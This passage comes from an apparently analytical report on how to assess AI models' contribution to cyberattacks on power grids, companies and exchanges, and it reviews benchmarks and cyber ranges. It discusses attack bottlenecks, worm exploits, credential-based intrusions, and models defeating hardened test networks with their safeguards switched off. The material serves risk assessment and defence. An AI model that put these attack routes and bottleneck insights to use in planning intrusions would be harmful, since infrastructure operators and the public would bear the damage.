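On either route, attackers appear to be limited mainly by their operational capacity to coordinate diverse abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI found no single narrow technical step that holds them back.

The simulation helps to explain why a single technical bottleneck is hard to find. Attackers might have a 50 per cent chance of getting into a control room, a 50 per cent chance of finding generators open to attack and a 40 per cent chance of overcoming the protection, which multiply to give the 10 per cent rate. Raising the last chance from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the rate, but so would doubling either of the others. A model that helped with any one step would therefore raise the rate, though attackers would still face the other two steps even if it solved that one completely.

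Coordination is different because it gets harder as the number of sites grows. Suppose the defenders at each site have a 1 per cent chance every month of noticing the attackers. The attackers then have a 94 per cent chance of going unnoticed for six months at one site, but only about a 5 per cent chance of going unnoticed at all 50 sites (0.99³⁰⁰). One discovery need not end the operation, but it would give every other utility a reason to look for intruders. Lee and colleagues left detection out of their simulation, so their attackers faced an easier task than real ones would.

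The other limit is the number of skilled people an attack needs. About 20 attackers handled three companies in Ukraine in 2015, or nearly seven per company. At that rate, 50 sites would need more than 300 people and 150 sites about 1,000, all of whom would have to be competent and keep the operation secret. The threat analyst Slowik told CIO Dive that earlier intrusions into the American grid were very manual, with humans involved throughout. Slowik thought a widespread blackout would mean disrupting many elements at once, which would probably require more sophisticated automation than any hackers had shown.

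Coordination may be a weaker obstacle than this suggests, partly because the sites are not all different. Tomes points out that utilities increasingly share the same equipment and communication standards, so breaking into 50 sites may take far less than 50 times the effort of breaking into one. Lee and colleagues, writing about defence, note that if every control room had the same equipment set up in the same way, one successful method could bring the attackers' success rate close to 100 per cent.

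The other is that AI may be better suited to removing this bottleneck than most others. A large team of skilled and trustworthy people is hard to assemble, but anyone who can run one copy of a capable model can often run hundreds. The attackers who targeted Kyiv in 2016 had already replaced much of the simultaneous human work with software. They still had to do the slow work of learning each site and staying hidden there, so a test of coordination should concentrate on that work.

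### How much depends on the assumptions

GovAI's finding is strongest when damage means direct losses. If an assessor counts five years of knock-on effects, so that a two-day blackout does enough damage, the attackers would hardly have to sustain anything. In 2003, restoring power to most customers took up to two days with nobody interfering. The hard part would be setting off a large enough cascade. Lee and colleagues think this takes less skill than destroying generators, because access to the operators' own controls might be enough to start one. The attackers would still have to act at several places, but they would have much less need to keep control of many sites during the recovery.

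An attack that causes $10 billion in damage requires less persistence for the same reason. GovAI considers such an attack qualitatively easier, so it prefers $10 billion as the threshold for triggering safeguards.

The faster operators can restart the grid, the more sites attackers must damage or hold, and the fewer groups can coordinate the attack. Tomes's one-day recovery estimate is reasonable for an undamaged grid in ordinary conditions. However, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University complain that published simulations of grid attacks often conflict because they rely on outdated or artificial grids and treat reserves differently. Most simulations also assume normal operation, although weaknesses often appear when a grid is already under stress. A strained grid might fall to a smaller attack and take longer to recover, so attackers might need to hit far fewer than Tomes's 400 generators.

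The choice of actor matters most. GovAI thinks top-tier states may already have the capacity for a $100 billion attack. Coordination is no longer a bottleneck for them, and outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation restrains them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a scenario built around this restraint, in which one of the world's leading cyber institutions prepares to cut off about a million American customers during a future crisis. It wants to inflict billions of dollars in losses but stay below the level that would make retaliation certain. At GovAI's cost per person, and with two or three people per customer, the outage would have to last most of a week to cause $2 billion in losses. The attacker would then be choosing an attack about fifty times smaller than the one it may be able to carry out.

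AI could weaken the restraint without adding any hacking skill. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that stealthier attacks would reduce the threat of retaliation and so might make attacks more likely. A capability test would miss this effect unless it also measured how well a model hides who is responsible. After a blackout affecting 100 million people, though, there would be few suspects, and the victim might retaliate without proof.

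The bottleneck finding is of little use for assessing unskilled attackers, because they lack nearly everything on the list. GovAI argues that a model good enough to let them carry out a $100 billion grid attack would likely pose more serious risks in other domains. So coordination is chiefly a bottleneck for the groups in between, such as a less capable state or a large criminal organisation that can already break into utilities but cannot maintain access to dozens of them and operate in them all at once. Assessors should give a model's help with coordination the most weight for these groups and much less for a top-tier state.

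### The abilities to test

The table lists the abilities an attacker would need in the $100 billion scenario. Causing $10 billion in damage also requires most of them, but at fewer sites and for less time, and interfering with recovery matters much less.

| Ability | Why the attack needs it | What a test should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Entering many organisations and reaching their control networks | The attack needs dozens to hundreds of targets | Success rate across varied sites, not the best result at one |
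| Learning unfamiliar control systems | Equipment and procedures differ between companies | Time and errors on a system the model has not seen |
| Predicting how equipment and the grid will respond | Both routes depend on a physical effect | Agreement with power engineers and realistic simulations |
| Staying hidden for months | Access at the first site must last until the final site is ready | Access kept over time against active defence |
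| Acting at many sites together | Spare capacity can absorb a few isolated failures | Change in performance as the number of sites grows |
| Interfering with recovery | Operators could otherwise restore most power in a day or two | Ability to adapt while defenders respond |
| Organising people and tools | The manual methods of 2015 would take hundreds of people | Human labour that the model saves over the whole operation |

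## When one capability can cause very large damage

Keeping a region without power for a week takes many abilities, used at many sites at once, but some attacks can cause losses in the billions without a coordinated campaign or any knowledge of OT. For those attacks, skill at a single intrusion, or at writing a single piece of attack code, may be most of what an attacker needs. A model that is only good at breaking into computers may therefore still be able to contribute to large-scale harm.

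### Self-spreading malware

A *worm* is malware that copies itself from one computer to another, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for GovAI, covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. Its two main cases are from 2017.

WannaCry, apparently released by North Korea to raise money, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a security researcher found and triggered a kill switch in its code. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion. NotPetya followed about six weeks later and hit roughly 670,000 machines. Russian attackers spread it through accounting software that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices.

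The usual $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's damage has little evidence behind it. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study with a published method. It counted $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. The supply-chain losses make up about 80 per cent of that total, and rival firms may have gained some of that revenue. A cruder estimate, scaled up from a Ukrainian minister's claim, is only $2.6 billion.

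Worms can also stop physical production without containing anything specific to OT. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) describes how a variant of WannaCry crashed about 10,000 factory-automation computers at the chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

This route is very different from an attack on a grid because a worm copies itself. The attackers who hit Ukraine's grid in 2015 had to learn each company's control system and then operate it. A worm's authors do their work once, and each infected machine then looks for others, so an extra victim takes them almost no extra work. But they give up control over who gets hurt, as when NotPetya damaged Russian companies too.

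### A rare exploit as the bottleneck

An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works without any action by the victim, gives the attacker at least an administrator's rights, and affects software on more than 10 million systems. They conclude that developing such an exploit is the primary bottleneck for data-damaging worms. GovAI found no single technical step that is the primary bottleneck in the grid case.

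Much of their evidence comes from a leak in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, including elite exploits. Within eleven weeks, WannaCry and NotPetya had both used them. These two attacks are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the dataset Halstead and Righetti used. Costs support the same conclusion. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the main exploit, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for comparable ones, while the part of the malware that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.

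The same leak shows that attackers need more than the exploit. Anyone could download the tools, and many lone hackers presumably wanted to use them, but the two destructive worms came from states. Even the North Korean one was full of errors. Microsoft had already issued a fix, so amateurs had perhaps three months before most machines were safe. Still, a lone attacker who got only the exploit from an AI model might be unable to build the rest of the worm.

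### How much AI could add

For each class of attacker, Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance of being able to launch a worm within a year and the chance that at least one member would be willing to. They multiply the combined chance of an attack by the damage it would do. The table gives their median estimates, assuming no further AI progress. Its last column is the product of the other three, whereas their published results come from simulations.

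| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Someone is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
| Individual professional hacker | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Leading state, team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The combined chance is about 4 per cent a year. The historical rate since 2009 is about 13 per cent a year, but it is based on two attacks that followed a single leak, so it is weak evidence of the chance in a normal year.

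States that can make a destructive worm usually have reasons not to release it. The people most willing to release one currently can't make it, but AI could change that. Halstead and Righetti imagine a study finding that frontier models enable a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Replacing 0.1 per cent with 25 per cent in the second row raises that group's chance of an attack 250-fold, to 1.7 per cent. If the models also raised the group's chance of completing the rest of the attack from 8 to 50 per cent, the overall chance would be nearly 11 per cent. A test that covers only exploits could therefore miss most of the increase.

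The estimate may also be too low, because the calculation treats everyone in a class as equally capable and has no term for the number of people in it. The survey respondents put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If a quarter of them could develop the exploit, and 8 per cent of those could do the rest, 200 to 2,000 people could launch a worm. The risk would then depend on how many of them wanted to. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

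They assume an attack would do $10 billion to $150 billion of damage. The upper figure draws on another set of Lloyd's scenarios, in which a global ransomware worm costs $85 billion to $193 billion. They think WannaCry without its kill switch, or NotPetya built to spread worldwide, could have caused around $100 billion of damage in 2017. Newer versions of Windows and better detection make damage on that scale harder to cause now.

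With these figures, the imagined AI capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. This estimate of marginal damage is for a model that anyone can download and that has no safeguards, so it overstates the risk from a model that a company keeps on its own servers and monitors.

Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 people with strong forecasting records took part in the first round, in summer 2025. The median expert put the probability that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at about 12 per cent, rising to 41 per cent if AI had the imagined capability. The median forecaster's estimate rose from about 5 to 15 per cent.

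The rough tripling is more believable than the percentages. Only four experts answered the second round, some experts had commented on drafts of the study, and all respondents had read a 16-page briefing based on it. They also disagreed widely about motives. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any team of ten experienced hackers would be willing to launch a worm at 4 per cent, while the median expert said 60 per cent and the median forecaster 90 per cent.

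The median respondents expected AI to reach the study's hypothetical threshold between 2029 and 2032, which now looks much too late given what OpenAI's Astra can do. But the threshold concerns what a quarter of moderately skilled people can do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

### Worms that adapt

Halstead and Righetti left out worms that can change their own code after release. Reviewers had told them that such a worm, or one combining many weaker exploits, might do similar damage without an elite exploit. They accept that these worms could justify different capability thresholds, which a model might reach sooner.

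*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) presented a prototype of roughly this kind, which its creators ran only in an isolated virtual environment. David Lie, who gave them feedback on the manuscript, said in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions, whereas this one can learn and so does not depend on a single weakness.

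Attackers can't pack the leading closed models into a worm, because they can't download them and most computers are probably too small to run them, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, told the newspaper that there is usually a meaningful gap between laboratory results and significant real-world damage. His caution is fair, but model access and size will constrain attackers less as downloadable models get smaller and better. Elite exploits are the bottleneck for worms like those of 2017, but an assessor shouldn't assume that they will remain the bottleneck for every worm.

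### One intrusion at a point of concentration

An attacker can also cause very large losses by breaking into one company on which many others depend.

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide broke into Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told the Senate that the group had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The ransomware reached only the company's IT systems, but Colonial shut the pipeline for six days as a precaution, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel.

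Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but there is no agreed figure for the wider loss. The pipeline normally carried about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, so at a wholesale price of roughly $2 a gallon, six days of fuel was worth about $1.2 billion. Most of that fuel was only delayed, so the economic damage was probably well below that figure.

The operator, not the attackers, stopped the physical service, so DarkSide didn't need to know how a pipeline works. A test showing that a model knew nothing about OT would not have warned assessors of this outcome. A threat model for infrastructure therefore has to include what frightened staff will do when they can't tell how far an intruder has got.

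The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 was far more expensive. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, handled about 15 billion medical transactions a year, including insurance claims from pharmacies and hospitals across the United States. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that criminals had used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They encrypted the company's systems nine days later.

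Many pharmacies and hospitals couldn't process claims normally for weeks, and Change Healthcare didn't fully restore its claims clearinghouse until November 2024. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion, which excludes what hospitals and doctors lost. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine required far more from its attackers but probably cost only millions of dollars.

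Getting in was easy in both American cases, so a model that helped only with entry would have added little. It was harder to find a badly protected company whose failure would stop many others. Attackers also needed to take over enough of the network to do serious damage before anyone removed them. A *cyber range*, a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal, can test this takeover stage if it includes active defence. It can't show how much depends on the victim, so the assessor has to study that separately by asking which companies have no ready substitute.

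Criminals may also prefer to avoid such targets. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners, but Halstead and Righetti note that it arrested members of DarkSide after the Colonial attack caused a diplomatic incident with the United States. A hostile state or a lone attacker who wanted to cause disruption would have little reason to hold back.

### A theft of $6.3 billion

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The theft took minutes, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. The WannaCry worm did at least $1 billion of damage but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, so a state that wants money has good reason to prefer theft to a worm.

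The transfer was quick, but Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that Binance's early inquiries also concerned an engineer's compromised laptop. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft shows how much one intrusion can cost but provides very little evidence about uplift from the attackers' own models.

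Whether the Binance theft would count towards a damage threshold depends on the threshold's wording. California's SB 53 counts loss of property and lists theft among the crimes it covers, and the theft easily exceeds its $1 billion threshold. It would still fall outside the definition because people appear to have run it, not a model acting without oversight. It is also far too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is based on economic damage.

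"Economic damage" is harder to define because a theft mostly moves wealth from the victim to the thief, while NotPetya made the world poorer by destroying data and stopping work. Binance covered its customers' losses from company funds and soon announced that it had replaced everything stolen. The FBI has seized more than $1.2 billion of the cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. If Binance gets that back, its loss will be about $5.1 billion, but the loss to the economy as a whole may be much smaller.

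The Binance theft transferred money, but that transfer may do more harm than destroying the same amount of property. American officials say that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of money for North Korea's weapons programmes. Losses from destructive attacks can also include transfers, since some of NotPetya's $10 billion was revenue that moved to competitors. A threshold should therefore state whether it counts the victim's loss or the loss to society. An assessor should count the Binance theft in full as a loss to the victim, but nobody yet has a good figure for the loss to society.

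The thieves also had to turn the money into something they could spend. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, described days of seemingly automated transactions to hide where the funds came from. A model that helped with laundering would make theft more attractive, but laundering happens after the victim has lost the money. The step that causes the damage is gaining control of the people or systems that can approve a large transfer.

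### Many modest crimes

*Single-event damage* is the loss from one attack. *Cumulative damage* is the total from all attacks over a period, usually a year. Even if every attack using a company's model caused less than $1 billion in damage, the model could still raise the yearly total by much more than $1 billion.

Ordinary ransomware attacks can together cause very large damage. Suppose each successful attack brought in a ransom of $1 million. If a model made a thousand more attacks succeed each year, the ransoms would total $1 billion, before counting lost business and repairs. Because the damage would be spread across many attacks, newspapers would not report it as a billion-dollar cyberattack.

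Most assessments count only a single event. Halstead and Righetti say their model stops at the first major worm because a first attack might frighten companies into improving their defences or might inspire copycats, and nobody knows how to model the balance. They add that developers' safety policies are meant for sudden catastrophes, which could happen before society has had time to respond. SB 53 reinforces this practice by requiring the losses to come from a single incident.

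Those are reasonable grounds for treating a sudden catastrophe differently, but not for ignoring other losses. In their survey, Halstead and Righetti also asked about total damage from data-damaging worms in 2026. With the imagined AI capability, the median expert's expected total rose by $52 billion, from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median forecaster's by $23 billion, from $10 billion to $33 billion. The increase in the model of the first attack was only $1 billion to $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the totals without the capability implausible, because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year. They expect the largest worms to account for most of the harm, since worms spread exponentially. Fraud and ordinary ransomware do not spread by themselves, so many small losses from those crimes could easily outweigh the few large ones.

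Estimating cumulative losses means multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the loss per success, all of which are uncertain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a small check on such estimates for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The researchers replaced three of their estimates with false ones and asked an expert to review the whole scenario. Each time, the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only three estimates, and the expert knew that some values might be false.

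A model that never beat a skilled professional could still do great harm if it let many unskilled people do what professionals already do. For this kind of harm, a model's best performance matters less than how cheaply it produces ordinary results. The right experiment has novices attack realistic copies of small companies' systems with and without the model, and compares how many succeed and what each attempt costs them.

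### The route fixes the test

A worm, a power cut lasting several days or ten thousand ransomware attacks could each cause a $10 billion loss, but they would require different abilities from the attackers. Assessors should therefore choose tests based on how the damage would be caused rather than how large it would be.

| Route | Likely bottleneck | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Worm like those of 2017 | An elite exploit, then a working worm for less skilled attackers | Whether moderately skilled people can do each part with the model's help |
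| Worm that adapts | Spreading across varied machines with a model small enough to run there | Spread through an isolated, defended network of different systems |
| One intrusion at a point of concentration | Control of a company without a ready substitute, before defenders react | Complete intrusion in a cyber range with active defence, plus a study of who depends on the target |
| Very large theft | Control of the people or systems that approve transfers | Sustained deception and misuse of access in a simulated company with payment checks |
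| Many modest crimes | Skilled labour and cost per attack | Novices' success rate and costs, with and without the model |
| Long regional power cut | Coordinating many abilities at many sites | Tests of OT knowledge, persistence and coordination |

A test result can matter a great deal in one row and hardly at all in another. An excellent score for finding and exploiting unknown flaws is direct evidence about the first row. It is much weaker evidence about a repeat of Colonial Pipeline or Change Healthcare, where the attackers logged in with stolen credentials. A poor score on coordination lowers the estimated risk of a long power cut but barely changes the estimated risk of the worm or the theft. When a threshold is defined only by a sum of money, an assessor has to examine every plausible route to that much damage before clearing the model.

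## Testing skill at single intrusions

Most public tests of AI hacking ability cover one intrusion or part of one. They range from solving a puzzle or exploiting a single flaw to taking over a simulated company network. A pass is hard to interpret without knowing where the model started, what counted as success, how much computing power it could use and whether anyone was trying to stop it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, has published results from tests of all these sizes. The model usually works as an *agent*, meaning software lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step without human input.

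### Capture-the-flag tasks

A *capture-the-flag task* (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle that ends when the model retrieves a hidden string, the "flag". Scoring is simple because the model either produces the string or doesn't. The public benchmark Cybench consists of CTFs taken from hacking competitions.

AISI has its own set of 96 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tasks' four difficulty levels. The easiest level suits someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest suits an expert with more than ten years in the field. A model typically gets five attempts at each task. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million *tokens* (the words and word fragments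 the model reads and writes), though AISI allows 50 million in some tests of the harder levels.

Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The suite soon became too easy to separate the best models. AISI estimates that six of the suite's tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle.

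These results seem to put Mythos Preview well above the performance threshold in METR's example tier, which is 50 per cent reliability on eight-hour challenges. But six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has only a few actual expert timings for them.

A CTF also makes the attacker's job easier because its designer has guaranteed that a solution exists and has limited the places to look, whereas a real intruder may spend a day on a machine that has no exploitable flaw. No time estimate captures this difference.

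### Exploit benchmarks

Some benchmarks use flaws in real software instead of invented puzzles. In CyberGym, the model has to reproduce a known flaw, and the testers can vary how much they tell it in advance. In CVE-Bench, it has to carry out working attacks on vulnerable web applications. To succeed in either, the model must demonstrably affect the software.

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100 per cent. A noze blog post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the score fell to 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The post also reports a score of 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, a harder test of exploitation.

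The score may have dropped because the model saw public write-ups of older flaws in training, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. Either way, the lower score is the better guide to flaws that defenders have not yet had time to fix. Even a score of 39 per cent should worry those defenders, because an attacker who can choose among flaws needs only one that works. SecurityWeek reported that Astra also found two zero-days by itself during an evaluation on recently disclosed flaws, which may be more worrying than its higher score on older ones.

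The security company Irregular tests individual skills separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On network attacks, the score rose from 94 to 100 per cent. Both scores reached the maximum, so they may understate the improvement. Evasion, the ability to avoid detection, rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. An average of the three scores would hide how little evasion improved, and evasion matters far more in an operation that lasts months than in one that lasts an afternoon.

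### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines, in which AISI planted the weaknesses that make an attack possible. The model starts with network access and a computer with standard hacking tools, and it must copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. The full attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, and a model that stops early gets credit for its progress, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

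*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens each. A newer version then finished it in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing the simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

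With only ten runs per model, two equally good models, each with a 45 per cent chance of finishing, would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 completions is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer version was better. However, that version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's range with industrial controls, which no model had done before.

Counting steps can also make a model look closer to the goal than it is. The best run in the seven-model comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 per cent, so the remaining steps were slower. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, because AISI's posts since April give 20 hours for the 32-step attack. Using the later figure to convert a result into hours of expert work gives an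 answer over 40 per cent higher.

### What more tokens buy

The same model gets further if it can use more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that progress rises with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. An attacker can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

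If each further tenfold increase in tokens also added about six steps, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 40 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps on average. AISI paid roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with this model, so the full attack would cost a little over $30,000. A gang seeking a ransom of $1 million could afford that. The trend would probably break down well before 40 billion tokens, because a model may reach a step that it can't do with any number of tokens. Still, a report that a model failed a range is hard to interpret without the token budget. AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens and expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond that.

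Attackers may not need to pay for larger budgets. Opus 4.6 completed half of the range's steps on average, and within about two months of that model's release, Mythos Preview had finished the whole range with the same budget.

### AgentCyberRange

The Last Ones is one network with one planted route, so a high score could reflect skill at that route alone. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on a much wider set of targets.

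Half of their benchmark tests whether a model can break in from outside. The model is given only the application's address and faces 110 flaws, including 18 zero-days, across 15 real web applications. The other half tests what the model can do once inside, using eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, most of them decoys. Software checks each claimed success, for example by looking for a marker that the model must leave on a machine it has taken over.

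GPT-5.5 did best, completing 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, the rates rose to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the weakness. GPT-5.5 detected 35 per cent of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11 per cent of those six away. Inside the networks, the systems wasted effort on machines with nothing to exploit. In one case they broke into a company wiki but did not search it properly for passwords, as an experienced intruder would do almost automatically.

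Results also varied widely between networks, with the best systems taking over nearly every machine in some and getting no further than the entry point in others. An assessor concerned with infrastructure should pay more attention to this spread than to the average, because a campaign needs access to many organisations with different networks.

The scores probably understate what the systems could do. Liu and colleagues stopped every task after two hours, and stopped network tasks after 500 steps if that came sooner. The systems also faced some simulated defences, which The Last Ones doesn't have.

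### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

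*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which the model starts with access to the network but no login. Its only instruction is to gain control of the research network by recovering a stored form of the main administrator's credential.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved the test in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have exceeded AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit.

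The models devised new techniques, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. The result is more impressive than a faster run through The Last Ones would have been, because nobody had designed a solution for the models to find.

Twelve successes in twelve runs still leave some doubt about reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do this about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The greater doubts concern the setting:

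- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.
- The goal was a single credential. The models didn't have to find valuable data, disrupt the business or keep their access.
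- One Windows protection for credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

The lack of responders is the most serious limitation. A 15-hour run gives a security team time to notice the intrusion and cut off the affected machines, but AISI can't say how often that would happen because no security team took part.

The router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result is little evidence of whether they can break through a company's outer defences. But the error matters less than it may seem, because specialists spent five months on this network and still left it in, and ordinary companies presumably make more such mistakes. Many intruders also start with a stolen password, which is better than network access.

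A test's result can depend on the access a model starts with. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that, in a Booz Allen test, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it began with an employee's stolen credential. It was also the only model to succeed from outside without a credential. A score from the first setting would not measure an attacker's ability to get in.

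How much the disabled safeguards matter depends on who controls the model. OpenAI can keep safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, though some users will try to get around them. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber skill. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if that gap held, a downloadable model of equal skill would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether downloadable models will match the largest recent jumps.

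The word "hardened" can also mislead. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the model defeated AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because the industry has no agreed standard for hardening. The Frontier Model Forum found limited consensus on what counts as a security "best practice", even though several developers' thresholds refer to well-protected targets.

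The table compares the settings. The results come from different models, so they do not rank the tests by difficulty.

| Test | Where the model starts | What counts as success | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level CTFs | At the puzzle | Retrieving the hidden string | Up to 50 million tokens | Mythos Preview, 73% |
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | Copying data from a protected database | Up to 100 million tokens | Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 runs |
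| AgentCyberRange, web | At a web application's address | A verified effect of the flaw | 150 steps, two hours | GPT-5.5, 16.1% |
| AgentCyberRange, networks | At one entry address | Markers on machines taken over | 500 steps, two hours | GPT-5.5, 31.7% |
| Zero Energy | On the network, without a login | The research network's administrator credential | Median use of 73.1 million tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs |

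### Tests chosen from observed attacks

Specialists designed both of AISI's company networks to resemble real ones. Testers can also start from attacks people have attempted. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of security breaches.

The Google DeepMind team condensed this material into seven typical attack patterns, including phishing, malware and denial of service (flooding a service with traffic until it fails). They chose the patterns based on how often they occur, how severe they are and how much AI might help. For each pattern, they looked for the bottleneck using breach timelines and experts' estimates of what each stage costs an attacker. They selected 50 unpublished challenges to test the important stages. Google's Gemini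 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including only one of the 12 hard ones. That model is now far behind the best, but the method is still useful.

This approach is useful mainly because it measures the time and effort an attack takes. A model that does in an hour what takes a skilled hacker a month could change how many attacks happen, even if it does nothing new. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, with typical attacks as the goods. The exercise also showed that most tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence.

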